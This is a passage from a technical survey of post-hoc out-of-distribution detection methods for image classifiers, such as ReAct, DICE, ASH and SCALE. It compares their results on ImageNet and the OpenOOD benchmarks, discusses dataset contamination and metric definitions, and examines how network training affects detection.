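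The step from activations to logits is less certain. Lower activations guarantee a lower average logit for a class only if its weights are mostly positive, so the proof assumes that each class's weights have a positive sum. This can't hold for every class in a network whose class weight vectors add up to nearly zero. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a constant to all the weights, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but changes the energy score by an amount that depends on the input. They report that ReAct worked in their experiments without this adjustment, so the proof describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't fully account for the results.

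### Where the large activations come from

Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation causes the large activations. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean from each activation and divide by a stored standard deviation, both computed from the training data. If these values don't fit an unfamiliar image, the normalised activations can be abnormally large.

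To test this, the experimenters recomputed the means and standard deviations on a batch of OOD pictures. The activations became about as regular as those of ImageNet pictures, and the mean AUROC over four OOD datasets rose from 86.2% to 97.1%, compared with 93.0% for ReAct. This supports the explanation, but the comparison is uneven because the experimenters had to know which pictures were OOD. Normalising those pictures differently from the ImageNet ones could itself have made the two groups easier to separate.

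Poorly fitting stored statistics can't be the only cause, because ReAct also helped networks that don't store any. It lowered the mean FPR95 from 50.3% to 26.8% for a network with weight normalisation, which rescales the weights and stores no activation statistics. With group normalisation, which computes its statistics afresh for each input, the FPR95 fell from 66.3% to 51.6%. The weight-normalised network also had much more irregular activations for unfamiliar pictures.

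*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* uses the batch-normalisation layers to set the clipping limits. Its method, BATS, clips each feature at both ends, to the range from $\mu - \lambda\sigma$ to $\mu + \lambda\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation that the layer gives that feature on training data, and $\lambda$ sets the width. In the paper's tests on a ResNet-50, BATS had a mean FPR95 of 27.1%, compared with 32.2% for ReAct.

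The paper explains the benefit of clipping by its effect on familiar inputs. Extreme feature values are rare in training, so the classifier handles them poorly, and a familiar input that has some can get an unusual score. Clipping makes the scores of familiar inputs less variable, so the detector mistakes fewer of them for unfamiliar ones. If $\lambda$ is too small, though, clipping also distorts ordinary features and detection gets worse. This explanation is compatible with ReAct's, since a cap can both lower the scores of unfamiliar inputs and make the scores of familiar ones less variable.

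### Keeping only the weights that matter

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, changed the last layer's weights instead of capping activations. DICE first measures how much each activation $j$ contributes on average to the logit of each class $i$:

$$V_{ij} = w_{ij} \times \text{average of } h_j \text{ over the training data}$$

It then keeps the weights with the largest contributions across the whole table and sets the rest to zero. It uses this reduced set of weights for every input.

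Suppose a class has weights (2, 0.5, 1.5) and familiar inputs have average activations (3, 0.2, 2). The three contributions are 6, 0.1 and 3, so a typical familiar logit is 9.1. An unfamiliar input with activations (0.5, 14, 1) gets a logit of 9.5, of which 7 comes from the second activation, which contributes only 0.1 for familiar inputs. Pruning the second weight reduces the familiar logit to 9.0 and the unfamiliar one to 2.5.

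Sun and Li argue that pruning helps by reducing noise. In their CIFAR-10 network, the "airplane" logit depended on a small subset of activations when the input was a picture of an airplane, but house numbers from SVHN also triggered many others, to varying degrees. If the activations' contributions to a logit are independent, the logit's variance is the sum of their variances, so removing some contributions reduces it.

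Lower variance alone doesn't explain the improvement, because removing useful weights lowers it too. Pruning must also preserve the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For a CIFAR-100 network, Sun and Li found that the average difference in maximum logit between the two was 6.7 with all the weights, 7.3 after they removed 70% of them, and 7.9 after they removed 90%.

On ImageNet, they also compared DICE with other ways of removing 70% of the last layer. The table gives the mean FPR95 over four OOD datasets.

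| What was removed | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain energy score) | 58.4% |
| Weights with the smallest contributions (DICE) | 34.8% |
| Weights closest to zero | 52.8% |
| Random weights | 76.3% |
| Random activations | 83.9% |
| Activations with the smallest weight vectors | 90.8% |

The choice of which weights to remove matters. Removing those closest to zero leaves large negative weights in place, and Sun and Li attribute much of the noise to these. On CIFAR-100, removing only 10% of the weights with DICE brought a large improvement. DICE removes the most negative contributions first, so much of the harm seems to come from weights that normally push a logit down, rather than from weights that have almost no effect.

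### Pruning and rescaling each input

ReAct and DICE both need statistics from familiar data. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) proposed ASH, which uses only the input's own activations. Its best-known version, ASH-S, has four steps.

1. Add up all of the input's activations to get a total, $Q$.
2. Set the smallest ones to zero, for example the lowest 90%.
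3. Add up the remaining activations to get $Q_p$.
4. Multiply the remaining activations by $e^{Q/Q_p}$.

A simpler version, ASH-P, prunes without rescaling. ASH-B also prunes, but then sets each remaining activation to $Q$ divided by the number of remaining activations.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, kept the scaling factor but dropped the pruning. Their method, SCALE, computes the logits as

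$$z = e^{r}\,Wh + b, \qquad r = \frac{Q}{Q_p}$$

The ratio $r$ measures how evenly an input's activations are spread. If the largest 15% of activations hold half of the total, $r$ is 2 and the factor is 7.4. If they hold 80%, $r$ is 1.25 and the factor is 3.5. A temperature also rescales logits, but by the same factor for every input.

The table shows each method applied to the inputs from the first example. The pruning methods keep only the largest of the three activations (or any one of them if they are equal), and SCALE uses that activation to compute $Q_p$.

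| Method | Familiar (2, 2, 2) | Unfamiliar (0.2, 0.2, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 7.4 |
| ReAct, capped at 2.5 | 6 | 2.9 |
| ASH-P (pruning only) | 2 | 7 |
| ASH-S (pruning and scaling) | 40.2 | 20.1 |
| SCALE (scaling only) | 120.5 | 21.3 |

Pruning alone hurts detection here because it removes two thirds of the familiar input's total but hardly any of the unfamiliar input's. Scaling corrects the order because $r$ is 3 for the familiar input and only 1.06 for the unfamiliar one.

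### Results on ImageNet

The papers used the same four OOD datasets for networks trained on ImageNet-1K: iNaturalist, Textures, and two scene collections, Places365 and SUN. The table gives averages over the four, as the original papers reported them.

| Method | ResNet-50, FPR95 | ResNet-50, AUROC | MobileNetV2, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.0% | 82.0% | 73.5% |
| Energy score | 58.4% | 86.2% | 62.4% |
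| ReAct | 31.4% | 93.0% | 45.0% |
| DICE | 34.8% | 90.8% | 41.9% |
| DICE and ReAct together | 27.3% | 93.4% | 31.6% |
| ASH-P | 50.3% | 89.0% | 57.2% |
| ASH-B | 22.7% | 95.1% | 35.7% |
| ASH-S | 22.8% | 95.1% | 38.7% |
| SCALE | 20.1% | 95.7% | not reported |

The averages combine very different results on individual datasets. On the ResNet-50, ReAct accepted 47% of the textures and ASH-S accepted 12%, but ReAct did better on scenes from Places365, accepting 34% compared with 40% for ASH-S. On MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, the combination of DICE and ReAct beat every version of ASH.

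The gains also depend on which score is used. Sun and colleagues found that ReAct lowered the FPR95 on ImageNet by 27 points with the energy score, 12 with ODIN and 9 with the MSP. One likely reason is that the softmax cancels the part of the drop in the logits that is the same for every class.

### Does pruning help or hurt?

Xu and colleagues argue that the scaling in ASH helps and the pruning hurts. They assume that activations follow normal distributions with negative values set to zero, and that the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for familiar inputs. Using several approximations, they show that for a suitable pruning percentile, the largest activations make up a smaller share of the total for familiar inputs. Pruning therefore removes a larger share of the total for these inputs, as in the small example, and scaling enlarges their activations more.

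Two measurements on a ResNet-50 support the argument. The ratio $r$ clearly separated ImageNet images from iNaturalist images. When Xu and colleagues applied scaling and pruning separately, the AUROC for scaling rose until the percentile reached about 85, while the AUROC for pruning fell. The AUROC for ASH, which does both, was between the two.

The experiments by Djurisic and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the claim that pruning hurts. Pruning alone improved on the plain energy score for both networks in the table above, and for DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also pruned 65% of the activations and replaced the rest with random numbers between 0 and 10. This still gave an FPR95 of 45.4% on ImageNet, compared with 58.4% for the energy score. The random numbers carry no information about the total of an input's activations or how evenly they were spread, so the improvement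 must come from which activations were largest.

The evidence for scaling is stronger. With pruning still at 90%, multiplying by the ratio instead of its exponential raised the FPR95 of ASH-S from 22.8% to 36.7%, so the size of the factor matters a lot. SCALE also did better than ASH-S on three of the four datasets, all except Textures. Pruning can help an unscaled score, but it seems to add little once activations are scaled.

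ReAct and SCALE may largely exploit the same difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Both rely on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs produce uneven activations, with a few large values among many small ones. ReAct caps the large values, while SCALE multiplies uneven activations by a smaller factor.

### Later methods

Most successors also use a separate scaling factor for each input, but compute or apply it differently. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) computes the factor from the penultimate activations but applies it to the logits. Its only hyperparameter, a percentage, worked best at 5% on all five architectures tested.

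*AdaSCALE* replaces the fixed percentile with one that varies by input. It changes a few pixels and measures how much the strongest activations shift, which tends to be more for unfamiliar inputs. It then corrects this shift, compares it with a reference distribution and converts the result into a percentile, so that inputs with stable activations get a larger scaling factor. On a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with SCALE's companion training method, AdaSCALE's FPR95 was about a fifth lower than SCALE's for far-OOD inputs and about an eighth lower for near-OOD inputs.

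Two methods from 2026, DAVIS and Catalyst, did much better than AdaSCALE on small images but not on ImageNet. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, *DAVIS* reports an FPR95 of 15.0% for its method combined with DICE and 40.0% for AdaSCALE. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, AdaSCALE was 4.5 points better. Catalyst, another scaling method, reached 39.5% on CIFAR-100 when combined with ReAct, compared with 58.4% for AdaSCALE, but the two were nearly equal on ImageNet, at 16.5% and 16.9%.

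### Choosing the percentile

All of these methods need at least one setting, and a bad choice can make detection worse than leaving the activations unchanged. The table shows how ReAct's percentile affected a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Accuracy is the share of ImageNet pictures the network labels correctly when it uses the capped activations for classification too.

| Percentile | Cap | FPR95 | Accuracy |
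|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | none | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.6% | 67.1% |

At the 65th percentile, the cap lowers so many ordinary activations that familiar inputs lose their advantage in score over unfamiliar ones. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile by testing seven values on pictures of random noise, so they needed no realistic OOD examples. Zhang and colleagues instead tune each method's settings on held-out OOD pictures whose classes don't appear in the test data. For ImageNet they use 1,763 pictures from OpenImage-O, which also supplies some of the test pictures. Tuning on held-out pictures is fairer than tuning on the test set, but it still assumes the developer has some idea what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

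The best pruning percentage for ASH varies by network and dataset. ASH normally uses a separate cut-off for each input. When Djurisic and colleagues used one cut-off from the training data for all inputs, the FPR95 of ASH-S at 90% pruning rose from 22.8% to 54.7%. Applying the method earlier in the network was worse still, reducing accuracy to 5% at the end of the third of the ResNet-50's four blocks.

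The loss of accuracy is avoidable. A system can use the altered activations only for the score and take its answer from the original ones, as Sun and colleagues point out. Only the last layer has to run twice, which costs very little. If a system uses the altered activations for both purposes, ASH-S at 90% pruning lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 75.0%. SCALE left accuracy unchanged in the tests by Xu and colleagues, because it multiplies all of an input's activations by the same factor. (In principle the unscaled bias could still reverse two nearly tied classes.)

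### Why the network matters

Zhang and colleagues found that on ImageNet, ReAct and ASH did very well with a ResNet-50 but lost much of their advantage with two vision transformers, ViT and Swin. The networks' activation functions and normalisation may be part of the reason.

In a ResNet, the penultimate activations are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. Their size indicates how strongly a feature is present, with values near zero meaning that it is absent. Pruning small values therefore removes weak evidence, and the ratio $Q/Q_p$ is always at least 1. Transformers mostly use GELU, a smoother function that lets some negative values through. They also apply layer normalisation near the output, which subtracts the mean of each input's activations and divides by their standard deviation. About half of the results are typically negative, and a strongly negative activation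 can be evidence for a class if its weight for that class is also negative. ASH sets such activations to zero along with the unimportant ones.

Layer normalisation also undermines the scaling factor, because subtracting the mean makes an input's activations add up to zero. For activations of (1.5, 0.1, −0.4, −1.2), $Q$ is 0, so $r$ is 0 and the factor is 1, as it would be for any other input. In real transformers, learned adjustments after the normalisation move the total away from zero, but the total no longer measures how strongly the network responds. ReAct also has less to correct, because dividing by the input's own standard deviation shrinks any activation that is far larger than the rest.

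The results also vary among networks that use ReLU. On VGG-16, ASH-S at 90% pruning lowered the FPR95 only from 54.3% to 52.1%, whereas ASH-B lowered it to 32.2%. VGG-16 doesn't average its last activations over the image, so many of them are probably zero already. The largest 10% would then make up nearly all of the total for every input, which would leave $r$ close to 1. Raising the pruning level to 99% lowered the FPR95 of ASH-S to 41.5%, which is consistent with this explanation.

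On CIFAR-10, ASH raised the mean AUROC of a DenseNet from 94.6% to 96.6% in the original tests. With a ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues measured a far-OOD AUROC of 78% for ASH and 91% for the plain energy score. The two sets of tests also used different OOD datasets, so the change of network may not fully explain the conflicting results.

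## Which score ranks inputs best when all are tested alike?

No score ranks inputs best on every dataset and network. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ASH and SCALE detect far-OOD images much better than the MSP does. Their gains are smaller on near-OOD images. On small images or with some newer networks, the MSP often beats the methods meant to replace it.

The original papers can't show which score ranks inputs best because they used different networks and different unfamiliar images. Yang, Wang and colleagues also point out in *OpenOOD* that some papers reported results only on datasets where their method did well, and that some tests had become too easy, with scores above 99%. In 2022 they released a benchmark that ran 35 methods with the same code. Zhang and colleagues then made the rules stricter in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

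### The OpenOOD v1.5 tests

For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a subset with 200 of ImageNet's classes), Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18 three times and average the results. For ImageNet-1K they use a single publicly available ResNet-50, so those results include no measure of random variation.

Each ID dataset has a near-OOD and a far-OOD group. For CIFAR-10, the near group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group is handwritten digits, SVHN, Textures and Places365. For ImageNet, the near group is SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far group is iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. NINCO contains 5,879 images that its makers checked by hand. The benchmark averages over datasets, not images, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard.

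OpenOOD chooses settings such as ReAct's cap by taking the value with the highest AUROC on held-out validation images. For CIFAR-10, the out-of-distribution validation images are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that do not appear in the test.

The table gives the near-OOD AUROC followed by the far-OOD AUROC. The second row uses the MSP with a temperature chosen for calibration.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
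|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| MSP, calibrated temperature | 88.1 / 91.0 | 83.7 / 90.8 | 77.1 / 87.6 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Energy score | 87.6 / 91.2 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

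ASH is the best of these methods on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-1K, it beats the MSP by 10.5 points at far-OOD detection, so the large gain that Djurisic and colleagues reported for a ResNet-50 persists under stricter rules. At near-OOD detection, it beats the MSP by only 2.2 points. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, the only method in the table that beats the MSP at near-OOD detection is the MSP with a calibrated temperature.

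That small change deserves more attention because it needs only labelled familiar data and improved on the plain MSP in every column and in both groups for CIFAR-100. ODIN's input change and much higher temperature made near-OOD detection worse on all three datasets.

Some of the differences are too small to mean anything. On CIFAR-10, the near-OOD figures for the MSP, the maximum logit, the energy score and ReAct are within one point of each other, and ReAct's result had a standard deviation of 0.6 points between training runs. ODIN and ASH are clearly worse there.

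Other kinds of score also rank differently on different datasets. KNN, which measures how far an input's activations lie from the nearest training activations, reached 90.6% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, higher than every score in the table, but only 71.1% on ImageNet-1K, lower than all of them.

The group averages also hide differences between datasets. With ImageNet-200 as ID, *RankOOD* (2025) reports MSP scores of 80.4% on SSB-hard, 86.3% on NINCO and 88.4% on Textures, so NINCO is closer in difficulty to Textures, a far-OOD dataset, than to SSB-hard, the other near-OOD dataset. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the MSP even does better on near-OOD images (80.3%) than on far-OOD ones (77.8%).

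Newer methods have made more progress on near-OOD images. HyperAI's *Out Of Distribution Detection On Near Ood*, a page that tracks published results, lists an AUROC of 81.4% for SCALE with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. This is 5.3 points above the MSP's AUROC in OpenOOD. The page lists 84.0% for ISH, SCALE's companion method, but ISH requires training the network further.

### Flaws in earlier tests

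ODIN's best-known results came from settings tuned on images from the same OOD dataset as the test. Zhang and colleagues call this practice widespread. A developer who had samples of the unfamiliar inputs could train a classifier to recognise them. OpenOOD removes the advantage of tuning on the test's OOD dataset by using separate classes for validation, which may be one reason ODIN does much worse there than in its original tests.

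Another problem is that Liang and colleagues shrank pictures from LSUN and TinyImageNet to CIFAR size, which left obvious artefacts. A score can respond to these artefacts instead of the unfamiliar objects, so Zhang and colleagues excluded both sets. On shrunk TinyImageNet, Generalized ODIN cut the FPR95 for CIFAR-10 from the MSP's 52.6% to 4.2%. In OpenOOD's near-OOD test for CIFAR-10, Generalized ODIN's AUROC is only about one point above the MSP's. The two tests also differ in the network, the metric and some of the images, so the artefacts may explain only part of the difference between these results.

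ImageNet-O, another popular test set, is biased against the MSP. Its makers chose images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, the kind the MSP is most likely to miss. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider comparisons on it unreliable.

### Known objects in the unfamiliar data

In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common datasets used to test OOD detection on ImageNet. They found that many of the images were not OOD, because they showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

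| Supposedly unfamiliar dataset | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places (from Places365) | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these datasets include whole classes that overlap with ImageNet. For example, Places has the class "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". In other cases an object from an ImageNet class appears by accident, like a zebra among the pictures of "striped" textures.

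Unlike tuning on the test data, this error makes detectors look worse than they are, and it penalises good classifiers most. One test image shows an unfamiliar animal, a flying fox, in front of some oranges, which are an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as a failure to detect an unfamiliar image. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the image as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a success.

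A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a share $c$ of the images in an OOD dataset are really familiar and get the same scores as other familiar images. If the AUROC on the truly unfamiliar images is $A$, the measured value is

$$(1-c)\,A + \frac{c}{2}$$

because a familiar image outscores another familiar image half the time. With $c = 0.416$, as in SSB-hard, a perfect detector would get about 79%. Real detectors can exceed this limit, since known objects in the background tend to get lower scores than the main objects in ordinary ImageNet pictures, but they do so partly by missing objects they should recognise.

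In the ImageNet results, for example, ReAct accepted 34% of the Places images, which looked like a good result. But if 59.5% of the Places images show a known object, ReAct must have rejected images of known objects that make up at least a quarter of the set.

Removing the contaminated images can also change the measured gap between two methods. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the MSP with the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's activations lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for their normal variation. On Species, cleaning lowered the share of unfamiliar images accepted by 25.6 points for the MSP and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score, so the contaminated test had understated the Mahalanobis score's advantage.

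They built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid the problem. They inspected every image and removed any in which an object from an ImageNet class was even partly visible. To help them remember the 1,000 classes, they displayed a transformer's five most likely classes beside each image. OpenOOD v1.5 uses NINCO but also SSB-hard and Textures, so its ImageNet figures still contain some of this error.

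Even a clean test set may resemble data the network was trained on. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, warn that many current networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which may have exposed them to images like those in OOD datasets taken from it and could inflate their results. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether such pretraining helped more with the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K than with the others, and found no substantial difference.

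### What the AUROC hides

The AUROC measures performance across all thresholds, including ones that no developer would use, such as a threshold that rejects half of all familiar inputs. Two scores with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently at the threshold a system uses.

The FPR95 avoids this problem, but OpenOOD v1.5 reverses the definition that Liang and colleagues used for ODIN. OpenOOD v1.5 sets the threshold to flag 95% of OOD inputs and reports the share of ID inputs that are also flagged. The first version of OpenOOD, in 2022, still treated ID as the positive class, so two FPR95 results labelled "OpenOOD" may not be comparable. Swapping the roles doesn't change the AUROC, which is the probability that an ID input outscores an OOD input.

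The definition of FPR95 can reverse which score does better. In the earlier invented case with 20 familiar pictures and 10 textures, the MSP had an FPR95 of 60% and the energy score had one of 10%. Under OpenOOD's definition, the detector has to flag all ten textures. With the MSP, it also flags the two ambiguous familiar pictures, so the FPR95 is 10%. With the energy score, the FPR95 is 100%, because one texture scores above everything else and the detector has to flag all 20 familiar pictures to catch it.

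This happens with real data too. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) report both versions. They trained classifiers on 54 kinds of plankton from Daya Bay in China and used 26 other kinds as near-OOD data. The table shows four scores on the same DenseNet-121 network.

| Score | AUROC | OOD accepted when 95% of ID is accepted | ID flagged when 95% of OOD is flagged |
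|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.4% | 35.3% | 18.9% |
| MSP, calibrated temperature | 94.8% | 31.8% | 18.7% |
| Maximum logit | 94.7% | 23.9% | 21.6% |
| Energy score | 94.7% | 23.6% | 21.5% |

The energy score and the MSP have almost equal AUROCs, but the energy score accepts a third fewer unknown plankton when the system has to keep 95% of the known ones. If the system instead has to detect 95% of the unknown plankton, the MSP wrongly flags fewer known ones. This gap is wider at 99% detection, where the energy score flags 73% of the known plankton and the MSP flags 45%.

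Which figure matters depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Han and colleagues prefer to fix the share of known plankton accepted, since images of valuable species are rare and a monitoring system should not lose them. A developer can also find the threshold for this definition from familiar data alone. As *TriScore* notes, the OpenOOD threshold depends on the scores of the OOD inputs, which a developer usually doesn't have in advance.

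Results on OpenOOD's version also leave much room for improvement. HyperAI lists an AUROC of 81.4% for SCALE on near-OOD images, but the corresponding FPR95 is 59.8%. A system that caught 95% of those unfamiliar images would also reject more than half of the familiar ones.

### Plankton, apple leaves and sorted food

The ranking changes again on specialised datasets. Han and colleagues tested 22 methods on nine kinds of network, using three groups of inputs: unknown plankton, bubbles and particles from the same cameras, and pictures from seven standard datasets such as SVHN and Textures. ReAct and ASH did worse than the MSP on all three groups. The best method overall was ViM, which adjusts the energy score by how far an input's activations depart from the directions common in the training data. It reached 96.3% on unknown plankton and 97.6% on bubbles and particles, compared with 94.4% and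 93.5% for the MSP.

These results are somewhat optimistic because Han and colleagues report each method on whichever network gave it the highest AUROC in the test itself. This mild form of tuning on test data favours methods whose results vary most between networks. Many of the figures for different methods also come from different networks, although the four scores in the table above all come from the same one.

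Changing the score hardly helped in a test on apple leaves. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to classify photographs of leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. Its balanced accuracy (the average over the five classes) was 93%. The out-of-distribution images showed cars, textures or flowers.

| Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy score |
|---|---|---|
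| Cars | 48.2% | 51.6% |
| Textures | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Flowers | 41.5% | 40.4% |

Neither score could separate leaves from cars, and both tended to rank flowers as more familiar than apple leaves. This may be because a healthy leaf is partly defined by having no spots, and a car has no leaf spots either, but Shah didn't test this explanation. The energy score became useful only after the network was trained to give leaves different energy scores from a separate set of unfamiliar images, which raised the AUROC to about 94% or more on all three datasets.

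Krumpl and colleagues are similarly cautious. They conclude from a much larger dataset that reliable detection remains unsolved even for images that look nothing like the training data. Their 3.1 million images show 444 kinds of small object, mostly food, falling through an industrial sorting machine. They photographed one class at a time and cleaned the machine after each run to keep known objects out of the unfamiliar data. They tested 22 post-hoc methods on four tasks, ranging from seven classes of almond product to 324 classes of food.

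### Do newer networks change the order?

*TriScore* tested many post-hoc scores on four ImageNet networks under OpenOOD's rules. Two are convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the newer RegNet, and two are vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. One of the scores, GEN, measures how widely the softmax probabilities are spread over the classes. Each figure in the table below is the mean of the near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs, and the last column averages the four networks.

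| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.6% | 87.1% | 79.8% | 81.5% | 82.3% |
| ODIN | 82.1% | 89.4% | 70.2% | 70.7% | 78.1% |
| Maximum logit | 83.0% | 91.9% | 75.9% | 80.2% | 82.8% |
| Energy score | 82.7% | 92.1% | 70.7% | 77.3% | 80.7% |
| ReAct | 85.5% | 83.6% | 77.5% | 81.9% | 82.1% |
| SCALE | 88.9% | 91.1% | 67.0% | 70.7% | 79.4% |
| GEN | 83.3% | 92.8% | 83.8% | 85.0% | 86.2% |

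The MSP is the worst score in the table on ResNet-50, but on ViT-B/16 it beats every score except GEN, leading the energy score by nine points and SCALE by 13. ASH falls from 87.0% on ResNet-50 to 52.4% on ViT-B/16, close to chance. On average across the four networks, the MSP beats ODIN, the energy score, ReAct and SCALE, and is only half a point below the maximum logit.

GEN is the most dependable score in this table. Like KL matching, it uses only the softmax probabilities, so the overall level of the logits doesn't affect it. Only CADRef had a higher average in *TriScore*, at 87.1%, but it also needs activations from the training data.

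In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the two transformers labelled about 81% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76% for the older ResNet-50, but showed no clear advantage in OOD detection. They suspect this is because researchers designed most post-hoc methods for convolutional networks.

The transformer design can't be the whole explanation. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and both the maximum logit and the energy score did much better than the MSP on NINCO. The maximum logit's gain came mainly from the easier classes, and it was no better than the MSP on the hardest ones. Across all their networks, only the relative Mahalanobis score (a variant that corrects for how unusual an input is in general) and scores based on cosines improved on the MSP fairly consistently.

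The same network design can also be better or worse at detecting unfamiliar images depending on its weights. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) studied networks from torchvision, a widely used software library that supplies trained image classifiers. They found that the library's newer weights are more accurate on familiar images than the older weights for the same networks, but significantly worse at detecting unfamiliar ones.

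## How does training change the quality of the scores?

The same score can work well on one network and badly on another of the same design, because training determines the activations and logits that the score uses. On some tests, better training raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) by more than 20 points, far more than switching to the maximum logit did. But some popular ways of raising accuracy make certain scores worse.

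### Accuracy helps, up to a point

*Open-Set Recognition* tested whether classifiers that are better at sorting familiar images are also better at detecting new classes. It trained small networks on some of the classes in each dataset and used the others as unfamiliar inputs. Across several datasets and training methods, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Part of this correlation must come from differences in difficulty between the datasets, since a hard dataset lowers both figures.

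A second test avoided this problem by using only classifiers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It used two sets of 1,000 new classes, one close to the familiar classes in ImageNet's tree of categories and one distant from them. Across network designs, the correlation was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the distant ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

The next step was to improve the training with more epochs (passes through the data), a better learning-rate schedule, more varied augmentation of the training images, and label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes. The table shows the AUROC for detecting classes withheld from training. The first column of results comes from an earlier paper.

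| Dataset (classes trained / withheld) | MSP, earlier training | MSP, better training | Maximum logit, better training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (6 / 4) | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| SVHN (6 / 4) | 88.6% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (6 / 4) | 67.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet (20 / 180) | 57.7% | 82.7% | 83.0% |

On Tiny ImageNet, improved training added 25 points, while changing the score added 0.3. When both used the improved training, a much more elaborate method that generates artificial unfamiliar examples during training was on average no better than the maximum logit. Much of the progress that earlier papers credited to new detection methods may therefore have come from better classifiers.

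*Open-Set Recognition* offers a theoretical reason for the correlation. Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so a classifier with a lower loss on unseen images of familiar classes should be better calibrated, and its low confidence should be a better sign of a new class. The last step is weak, because calibration concerns only familiar classes and doesn't measure how the network responds to new ones.

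A simpler reason follows from how the AUROC is computed. If a classifier labels a share $a$ of familiar inputs correctly, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{right}}$ is the AUROC for separating correctly labelled familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same for mislabelled familiar inputs. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured these at 90.7% and 67.7% for the MSP. If both stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would add 2.3 points to the AUROC, even if the network responded to unfamiliar inputs exactly as before. KNN, which measures distances between activations, has a much smaller gap (89.1% and 84.0%), so it would gain only half a point.

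In the same study, Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways, and averaged each network's AUROC over 21 scores and eight OOD datasets. Up to the standard network's accuracy of 76.2%, more accurate networks tended to detect OOD inputs better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08, which is so weak that extra accuracy is better described as uninformative than as harmful.

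Most of the less accurate networks had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. One such network had an accuracy of 75.9% and a mean AUROC of 88.9% with the alterations set to zero, but only 54.6% and 70.6% with the strongest alterations. The rise in the first half of the pattern therefore depends heavily on this unusual kind of training.

The average also hides differences between scores. As accuracy rose above that of the standard network, detection became clearly worse with SCALE and ReAct but hardly changed with GEN. In a statistical breakdown of the results, the particular pairing of network and score explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of either one alone, while the difficulty of the OOD data explained 34%. SCALE still had the best average rank, but SCALE, ASH and ReAct all did best or nearly best on the standard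 network, the kind researchers usually use to develop such methods.

### Label smoothing

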